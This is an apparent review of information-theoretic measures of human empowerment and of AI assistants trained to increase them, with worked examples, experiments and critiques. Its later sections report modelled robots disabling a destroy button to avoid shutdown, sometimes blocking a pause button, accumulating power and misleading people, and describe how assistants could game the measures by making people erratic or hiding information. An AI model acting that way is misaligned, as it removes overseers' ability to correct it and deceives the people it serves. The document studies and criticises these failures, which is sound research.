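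POWER also has a weakness, because it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Some choice of lottery ticket would win the jackpot, but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a version that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. This version distinguishes the official who knows that her switch is reversed from the one who does not. With random rewards for approval and refusal, the first scores 2/3. The second gets the worse outcome every time and scores 1/3, less than the 1/2 she would score if the service tossed a coin.

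### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power from a list of goals that the person might have. A goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all states in which the application has been approved. For each goal g, they calculate a capability C(s, g), the probability that the person would attain g from state s if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The capability is 1 if s already satisfies the goal and 0 if the process has ended without satisfying it. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability in the next state. Individual power combines the capabilities:

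individual power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals on the list.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The next table applies the formula to the switch, with approval and refusal as the two goals, no discount for delay, and ζ = 2.

| Version of the office | Success if she wants approval, refusal | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
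|---|---|---|---|
| Service follows the switch | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin flip replaces her choice on 20 per cent of days | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Service forces approval on half the days | 1, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Service approves everything | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service tosses a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Service reverses the switch and she does not know it | 0, 0 | 1 | −∞ |

Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which keeps the score at 0 or above. The table leaves out this requirement, as they do when they compare their measure with empowerment in a similar one-step setting.

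They derive the formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet:

- The names of the goals make no difference, the score rises with each capability, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. When comparing two situations, one can ignore any goal that is equally attainable in both. Together these conditions require a sum over goals.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, so that reliable options count for more. This requires ζ to be greater than 1.
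- A delay that discounts all capabilities equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. This requires each capability to enter the sum as a power, C^ζ.
- Power over two unrelated situations is the sum of the power over each. This requires the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, illustrate the preference for reliability with two people. One can choose between two certain outcomes, and the other can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. With ζ = 1, both score 1 bit, because 2 × 1 and 4 × ½ both equal 2. With ζ = 2, the first person still scores 1 bit, but the second person's sum falls to 4 × ¼ = 1, so her score is 0 bits.

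ζ is set to 2 for symmetry. If chance alone picks one of k goals with equal probability, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, as far below zero as complete control is above it. The formula for capability has a weaker justification. Heitzig and Potham give conditions that several formulas satisfy, and they call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic.

A person's individual power can fall when she gets more options, because the capabilities come from a model of how she behaves. Suppose she is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. Her individual power is highest with six options, at 1.03 bits, and drops to 0.70 bits with sixteen. Her empowerment with sixteen options is 4 bits, because it depends on what the options do and not on how well she picks among them.

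A goal about war and a goal about dust add equally to the sum, because the formula does not depend on what the goals are called. It therefore meets the objection about useless bits only if the list of goals leaves the dust out. If the list had a separate goal for each typeface, the office that refuses everyone would again score 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the score by splitting some goals into more variants than others. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But two states that differ only in the position of a dust particle would then count as two goals.

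### From goal success to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to the information measures through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the course of events that follows. It measures how much an onlooker who watches what happens could learn about what the person was trying to do. They assume that the person has one of N goals, that the onlooker considers all of them equally likely beforehand, and that the AI system does not know which one it is. With G for the goal, Aⁿ for the person's actions and Xⁿ for the states that follow, they prove that

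floor from goal success ≤ I(G ; Xⁿ) ≤ I(Aⁿ → Xⁿ) ≤ closed-loop empowerment.

The floor comes from a simple way of guessing the goal. The onlooker looks at which goal the events satisfied and guesses that one. This works if no course of events can satisfy two goals at once. If the person usually attains what she pursues, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, then limits how much doubt about the goal can remain. If the guess is wrong with probability at most e, the floor is

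B = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^(individual power) / N.

The floor is 0 if e is so large that the guess could be no better than chance. Otherwise, the floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. This is Massey's argument about messages and channels, with the goal in place of the message. The two quantities differ by the influence of actions that the goal does not explain. Suppose the service follows the switch on Monday and Tuesday, and the official cares only about Tuesday's decision, so she sets Monday's switch by tossing a coin. Her directed information is 2 bits, but the decisions reveal only 1 bit about her goal.

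That difference disappears when a person pursues her goal by a fixed rule, because an onlooker who already knows the goal learns nothing new from her actions. All her directed information is therefore information about her goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information conflicts with pursuing a goal, since maximising it requires random choices and an effective pursuer has little use for them.

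Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the ways a person could behave, so it is at least as large as the directed information for her actual behaviour. The difference is capacity she doesn't use. Leaving it unused isn't necessarily a failing, since a person with four possible goals never needs more than 2 bits to pursue one of them.

The office with forced approvals on half the days gives a numerical example of the chain. Suppose the official is equally likely to want approval or refusal and sets the switch accordingly. She succeeds on 75 per cent of days, so with ζ = 1 the floor is 0.19 bits. Because she follows a fixed rule, goal revelation and directed information are equal, at 0.31 bits. Her empowerment is 0.32 bits.

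Goal revelation can be less than log₂ N because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may lead to the same events. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, the events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal, however well the person carries out her plans.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show that the chain does not work in reverse. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, and her goal is to enter one of them. She also has a board of seven toggle switches that no goal involves. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. The AI system either enables the toggles and locks the rooms, or opens the rooms and freezes the toggles.

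With the toggles enabled, each step has eight distinguishable results, because she can flip one of seven toggles or leave the board unchanged. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter any one of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| What the AI system enables | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Success at each of the 4 goals |
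|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| Rooms | 3.70 | 2 | 100 per cent |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would lock her out of every room she might want. Adding toggles or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. She could use the toggles to signal which room she wants, which would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, but the doors would stay locked.

The board still scores higher if only final states are counted instead of whole routes, with 64 reachable patterns (6 bits) against five reachable places (2.32 bits). The example is artificial because the AI system must choose between providing useless and useful options, when a real assistant could often provide both. But an assistant with limited time or money faces a milder version of the same choice.

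### The rewired interface

High goal revelation does not imply success either. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and her interface delivers the one she pursues 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An onlooker can identify her goal with certainty in 90 per cent of cases and learns nothing about it in the others, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

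Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that the interface delivers the other goal. An onlooker who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's success rate falls from 90 per cent to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of goals. No quantity that stays the same when somebody relabels the goals can guarantee any level of success. Empowerment and directed information are such quantities because they do not refer to goals. Individual power changes under the swap because it depends on whether the events satisfied the particular goal the person was pursuing.

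Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had already met the problem in *First Contact* (2022), where they trained interfaces that turn a user's commands into actions. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, shuffling the keys at random leaves the information from commands to the next state unchanged, so training an interface to maximise that information does not favour a sensible layout. Reddy and colleagues added a second term, the information from the state to the user's commands. They assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so a bad layout would lower this term.

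Measuring individual power does not require the assumption about noise, but it does require a model of how the person responds. A user who learns the shuffled keys can attain her goals again, just as the official can once she notices that her switch is reversed. The swap reduces success to zero only while she acts as if nothing had changed. If we modelled learning as instant, the rewired interface would get a full score, whereas leaving learning out would make a brief inconvenience count as a permanent loss.

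### How far the measures agree

Both examples were designed to make the measures disagree. To see how the measures compare in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always chose the action most likely to achieve her goal.

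Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The order predicted by the chain held in all 50,000 states. Most of the information about goals that was missing from the events was lost to chance in the outcomes, and only a little was lost because different goals led to the same action.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Unrelated measures would pick the same one of 50 states only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation ranked above about 98 per cent of states on empowerment.

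Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that these environments favour agreement. The person might want any of the outcomes, so no influence is useless. No interface is rewired, either. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation therefore gives little reason to trust empowerment in a large environment with many outcomes that nobody wants.

The work is a preprint. Its authors report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the mathematical derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code. One author directed the work and revised the prose, while other Claude instances and Google's Gemini checked for errors. All three authors take responsibility for the result. The chain mainly combines two established theorems, and readers can check both examples by counting, so accepting the central claims requires little trust in the model.

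The assumptions limit the results more. The chain assumes that everyone can observe the full state of the world and that the person keeps one goal throughout a fixed period. All the figures depend on the list of goals and don't cover goals outside it. If an assessor uses a model of the person's behaviour, the conclusions apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound that an analyst can compute from interaction logs without such a model, though it still requires the list of goals.

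### Whether a measure can do without goals

Goal-free measures have a real advantage in that an assessor can calculate them without specifying what people want. Heitzig and Potham themselves argue that people's goals change, that observed behaviour does not determine them, and that any prediction of them is uncertain. An assessor who guesses people's goals wrong could report that they have kept their influence when they have lost the part they cared about.

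Heitzig and Potham partly address this reply. Their measure depends on how well a person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals, not on which goal she actually has. They hope to draw such lists from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data about any particular person. They also base a proposed objective for AI systems on this measure.

Goal-free measures are also less neutral than the reply suggests, because an analyst who calculates empowerment still chooses the output variable, its resolution and the horizon. If the analyst of the toggle board recorded only which room the person is in, the board would score 0 bits and the open rooms would score higher. That choice fixes the first example without a list of goals, although the analyst has to know that people care about rooms and not about toggles. Knowing this requires less information than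 listing people's goals, and people who want different rooms could agree on it.

Choosing a different output does not help the measure detect the rewired interface, because the swap changes neither the number of possible rooms or decisions nor how distinguishable they are. Only comparing what the person wanted with what she got can reveal the swap. In the benefits office, this comparison is easy because the law defines the possible decisions and an auditor can ask the official which one she intended. A list of goals for a whole society would have no such source, so whoever wrote it would decide which losses of influence the measure could detect.

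## AI assistants trained to increase human empowerment

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics with empowerment. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. To follow such laws, a robot would need to understand what counts as harm or an order. As Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) recount in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Salge and Polani's *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* instead combines the human's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and human-to-agent empowerment, which measures how much the human's actions can affect the robot's later states.

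These correspond roughly to the laws. Someone who is injured or locked in can reach fewer states, a broken robot can do nothing, and a robot that ignores orders has a human-to-agent empowerment of zero. But, as with the reversed switch, a robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would have the same human-to-agent empowerment as one that carried them out.

### The argument for widening options

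Du and colleagues kept only the human's empowerment and made it part of what an assistant learns to increase. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. An assistant often cannot tell what a person wants.
2. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with more options.
3. An assistant can therefore help by widening what the person can do, without knowing which option she will use.

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, estimates her goal and helps her reach it. Du and colleagues point out that this fails if she does not behave as the assistant's model assumes, or if her goal is not among those the assistant considers. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) add in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may not know their own goals and may change them. These problems matter less in tasks where there is little to infer,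 such as operating a lift with four buttons.

Turner and colleagues provide some support for the claim about options. They proved that keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions in many environments. But some goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected the couple's options would try to prevent them from having the child.

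The conclusion also needs assumptions that the first two steps do not establish. The new options must include some the person cares about, which is not guaranteed, as the toggle board showed. She must also be able to use them, and they should not come at somebody else's expense.

Du and colleagues also prefer empowerment because it favors helping people do things themselves over doing things for them. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Both get her there, but only clearing the path lets her stop halfway or turn back. An assistant that has inferred her destination has no particular reason to prefer clearing the path.

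### Diversity as a substitute for empowerment

The assistant in *AvE* learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its reward is

R = R(original) + c × (estimated empowerment of the human),

where the original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

In the first test, a simulated person tried to walk to a goal on a grid with blocks in her way. Only the assistant could move the blocks, but it could not observe the goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference over 100 random goals, starting the person either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

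| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true one | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
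| Diversity of final states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about where she wanted to go, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant did not get stuck this way, but it took nearly twice as many steps from the centre as an assistant with a short, correct list of possible goals. These results support the first premise only for tasks where the list is long or wrong. Du and colleagues say that goal inference is the better method when goals are easy to infer.

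Du and colleagues used the measure in the last row in place of empowerment for experiments with people, because calculating empowerment was too slow for an assistant that learns while someone plays. The program simulates a few random action sequences from the current state and calculates the variance of the final states.

Variance and empowerment can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has an empowerment of 1 bit, while one that can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10 has 3.46 bits. If each ends up at its reachable positions equally often, the variance is 25 for the first agent and 10 for the second. Variance also fails to separate control from chance. When the switch is set at random, outcomes vary just as much if the benefits service tosses a coin as if it follows the switch. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance in place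 of empowerment assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

They tested it with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A "copilot" could change the player's commands. Its input included the player's last 20 commands but not the position of the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained to land successfully and 50 with one that also received the diversity reward, without knowing how the copilots differed. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with the diversity reward and 17 per cent without it (p < 0.0001).

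This is good evidence that the reward made the copilot more useful, but weaker evidence that it gave the players more control. The player and copilot steered the same craft, and the random simulations measured how widely it could move, regardless of who was steering. Players rated their control higher with the diversity reward (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions. Their ratings of whether the copilot made parts of the task easier did differ significantly. Comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced the player's sideways control. When Du and colleagues set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented landing.

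Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques simplified the calculation in a different way in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022). According to Yang, Cakmak and colleagues in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), their assistant maximises the number of choices open to another agent, calculated from that agent's states but not its actions. Yang and colleagues warn that measures of which states remain reachable can miss a loss of influence. A person might reach as many places as before because others take her there, even though her own actions no longer determine where she goes.

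### Learning effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger environments, where random simulations become unreliable. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment. The total over time is

E = average of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ ; S⁺ | Sₜ),

where Aₜ is the person's action at time t, Sₜ is the state at that time and S⁺ is a later state, a random number of steps ahead. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, S⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average.

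The method estimates this contrastively, by training networks to give each later state two scores, one based on the present state and the actions of both the person and the assistant, and one that leaves out the person's action. The difference between the scores estimates how much the person's action changed the odds of that later state, apart from a constant that does not affect what the assistant learns. The assistant receives this difference as its reward.

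On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the variance method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the variance method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant helped a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

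| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one example, a pot at the top of the kitchen was nearly full, but the assistant waited until the cook put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to that same pot. It did this because it gave her action more effect. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, and it requires the assistant to see the person's actions.

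They also proved a link between effective empowerment and what the person gets. If J is her average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then

J ≥ (e/β) √E,

where e is about 2.718, E is in nats and β measures how strongly she favours actions with higher expected reward. For E = 0.25, the guaranteed reward is 0.5 if β = e, but only 0.14 if β = 10. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a person who chooses well, although she may in fact do better.

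The proof makes four assumptions:

- The person chooses actions according to their expected reward, taking the assistant's behaviour into account.
- Her reward function is drawn evenly from all ways of spreading reward over the states, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
- Every state can eventually occur.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is close to 1.

The even spread of rewards excludes the toggle board, where the person influences states nobody wants, and the assumption that she responds correctly to the assistant excludes the rewired interface. In the long-horizon limit that the proof uses, one action no longer directly affects the distant state, and the two are related only because both depend on the person's goal. The mutual information in E then measures something closer to how much her actions reveal about her goal than to their causal influence.

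### Completing only predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The method, Empower, trains the assistant to complete the obvious code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

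The training examples come from finished programs. The method cuts each program at a random point and treats the text before the cut as what the programmer has written so far. It then takes the longest stretch of the following text that satisfies

−log₂ p(stretch | text so far) < η,

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the stretch and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that stretch and stop. Suppose the next four tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.94, and all four have 0.47. With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability above 0.80, so the example ends after three tokens.

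The link to empowerment is an upper bound. Let N be the next token the programmer writes, and F the future text. Given the text so far, her effective empowerment from writing that token is

I(N;F) = H(N) − H(N|F) ≤ H(N).

If the next token is easy to predict, H(N) is small, so writing it gives the programmer little influence over the future text. Ellis and colleagues estimate H(N) as −log₂ p for the token that appears in the program. The assistant writes the tokens for which this estimate is low and leaves the others to the programmer.

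The bound does not show that the remaining tokens are important. If the future text includes the token itself, H(N|F) is zero and the bound is exact, but a choice among eight equally likely variable names then counts for 3 bits, while a choice between two equally likely algorithms counts for only 1. Predictable choices can also be important. If an official approves 95 per cent of applications, approval passes the threshold of 0.80, so an assistant trained by this rule could suggest approval every time. The official could still refuse an application, but she would have to notice which 5 per cent should be refused.

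Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution attempt written by a language model, so the training text contained no human choices. They then tested the assistants on 554 competition problems with another language model playing the programmer, which accepted or rejected each suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives results for an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with two models as the programmer.

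| Assistant | Solved (Gemma-3-27B as programmer) | Suggestions accepted | Solved (Llama-3.3-70B as programmer) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |

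Empower also solved the most problems when used with the two other assistant models. The smallest lead was 21.8 per cent against 19.8 per cent, a difference of about one standard error.

### The study with 18 programmers

In the human study, each of 18 participants received one of two Python problems. One was to simulate a player walking on a grid with lava, and the other a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

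| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

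The preference for Empower has a reported p-value of 0.015. This matches a one-sided test on 14 of 18 participants; a two-sided test would give 0.031. The differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletion (p = 0.012) were significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.240).

Empower made fewer suggestions, so participants accepted fewer from it in total, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant. The number of characters they deleted also depends on how long the accepted suggestions were. If these were as long as the average suggestion, participants deleted about 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent of the text from the other assistant. These percentages are rough because accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average. Still, the lower count of deleted characters does not by itself show that Empower's text was more accurate.

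The two assistants differed in training, suggestion length and number of suggestions at once, so participants could have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted less. Ruling this out would have required a third assistant whose suggestions were as short and rare as Empower's but chosen differently. The study also did not measure whether participants solved more problems or had more influence over the finished program.

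The simulations partly fill this gap. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the untrained assistant with a ten-token limit had far more of its suggestions accepted than Empower but solved far fewer problems, so short suggestions alone are not enough. The assistants trained on examples with a fixed number of tokens learned from the same programs as Empower and also did worse, so it matters where the training examples stop.

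The simulations used a threshold of η = 0.32, while the human study used η = 4, which accepts any stretch of tokens with a probability above 1 in 16. A 20-token stretch then needs an average probability of 87 per cent per token, compared with 99 per cent at η = 0.32. The simulations therefore tested a more cautious assistant than the one the participants used.

The evidence supports having an assistant stop when the next text becomes hard to predict, at least for competition problems. It does not show whether the rule helps by increasing empowerment or by limiting the assistant to text it is confident about, because a designer could adopt the same rule just to avoid wrong guesses. A test of the difference would need tokens that are predictable but consequential, or unpredictable but trivial, and an assistant that distinguishes predictability from consequence.

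### Effects on bystanders

The assistants described so far each help one person, and nobody else is affected. Yang and colleagues add a bystander, who shares the environment but whom the assistant has no instructions to help. They count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

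Yang and colleagues' test environment, Disempower-Grid, is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal and get a new one when they reach it. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

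| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

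Bystanders lost empowerment in several ways. One assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, and the assistant left the box there. This last loss came from failing to help, so a rule against interfering with bystanders would not have prevented it.

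The percentages count any drop, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50 per cent. A random assistant also becomes an easier baseline to beat as the assistant's abilities grow, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. This may explain part of the fall to 27 per cent, but it cannot explain the 96 per cent under goal inference, where the trained assistant left bystanders worse off than random freezing did.

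Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts, and the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly (p < 0.001). The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in a much smaller share of layouts in the main experiment, so these results do not show how often the joint objective would help in a typical layout.

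A sum can also favour taking all influence away from someone. In the office where two officials must both approve an application, each has an effective empowerment of 0.31 bits if both use their two settings equally often, for a sum of 0.62. If an assistant fixed one official's switch at approval, the other official would decide every case. She would have 1 bit and her colleague would have none, which would raise the sum to 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the sum would therefore fix the switch.

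### An objective for many people

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that discourages such trades. They start from individual power, which depends on how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals. If Iₕ is the individual power of person h, the power of the whole group at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ), summed over all people.

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their total power is the same, but P falls to −0.09. Adding a person with unlimited power does not change P, because Heitzig and Potham want the robot to focus on people who lack power.

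A larger ξ makes it harder to justify taking away someone's last bit. With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

In the two officials' office, each official can always get a refusal and can get an approval half the time, so each has an individual power of 0.32 bits with the usual ζ = 2. With ξ = 1, P is −0.68. If the assistant disconnects one switch, that official gets what she wants only half the time, by luck. Her individual power falls to −1, while her colleague's rises to 1. P then falls to −1.32, so the assistant would have a reason to leave the switch connected.

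The long-term objective covers later times and uncertain futures:

L(t) = −log₂ average of [Σ γᵤ 2^(−ηP(u))]^ρ, summed over times u from t onward.

Here P(u) is the group's power at time u, and the weight γᵤ shrinks as u gets further into the future. The parameter η discourages periods of low power, just as ξ discourages leaving individuals with little power. This η is unrelated to the threshold in Empower. The parameter ρ (rho) discourages uncertainty about future power.

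The robot chooses its actions probabilistically, favouring those with higher expected scores. If one action scores 1 bit more than another, the robot is 2^β times as likely to choose it, where β sets how strongly it maximises, so with β = 2 it chooses the better action four times as often. Heitzig and Potham chose this soft maximisation because the robot's model could be wrong and the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A robot that maximised the score completely could sacrifice those aspects for a small measured gain. However, soft maximisation also means that the robot will sometimes choose an action that its model predicts will disempower people.

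### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham derive mathematically from small models that the robot should limit the number of options it offers, since a person who makes mistakes can lose individual power when the list grows too long. They also derive that it should sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, confirms wrongly equally often, and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value with each step of delay. Her capability, the discounted probability of getting what she wants, is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 with one confirmation and falls to 0.958 with two, so the robot would most likely ask once. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not depend on whether an order was intended.

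The robot would also tend to make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better and reach more of their goals if they know what it will do. Salge and Polani's human-to-agent empowerment only requires the robot to respond differently to different orders, whereas here the person also has to know what each response will be.

The results about switching the robot off are less reassuring. In the model, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and she has more power over other matters while the robot is helping her. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless she is likely to use either button too often or her power depends too much on the robot's help.

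Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it, so they do not consider it clearly undesirable. This reply depends on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness. A robot that overestimated its help would be more likely to block the pause button, and people would then lose the simplest way to correct the error. To reduce people's dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even reducing human power.

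They offer other predictions without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, to divide resources fairly equally in most cases, and to withhold tools that people would probably use to harm themselves or others. They also expect some behaviour that users might not welcome:

- The robot might gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares everything it finds, some findings may be usable only by the robot.
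- It might give people false beliefs about one another. If everyone would be better off cooperating but expects the others not to, the robot could raise the group's power by misleading them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between people's beliefs and the robot's own model of how others behave.

The analysis assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the world, including how people act on each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests and methods for larger models to later work, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. They are particularly concerned about "wishful thinking", in which errors in the model of human behaviour or a convenient choice of goals lead the robot to overestimate people's power. They also leave open how the measure should account for people's ability to affect one another's power, and who counts as a person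 when the robot's actions affect a very large population.

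## How the measures can be gamed

A wrong model can accidentally make people's power look greater than it is. Training can do so systematically, because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not people gain control. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the toggle board over the open rooms, and one that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to fix the rewired interface. An AI system can also raise scores without giving people more control by making them erratic, delaying their irreversible choices, undoing their decisions later or steering what they choose. An institution can do the same by picking convenient definitions.

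### Making people erratic

When the service always follows the switch, an official who reads the files and rightly approves nine applications in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.469 bits a day, less than the 1 bit she would have by tossing a coin. An AI system rewarded according to this measure therefore gains by hiding the files so that she tosses a coin, although she then gets half the cases wrong. Anything else that makes her choices less predictable also raises the measure.

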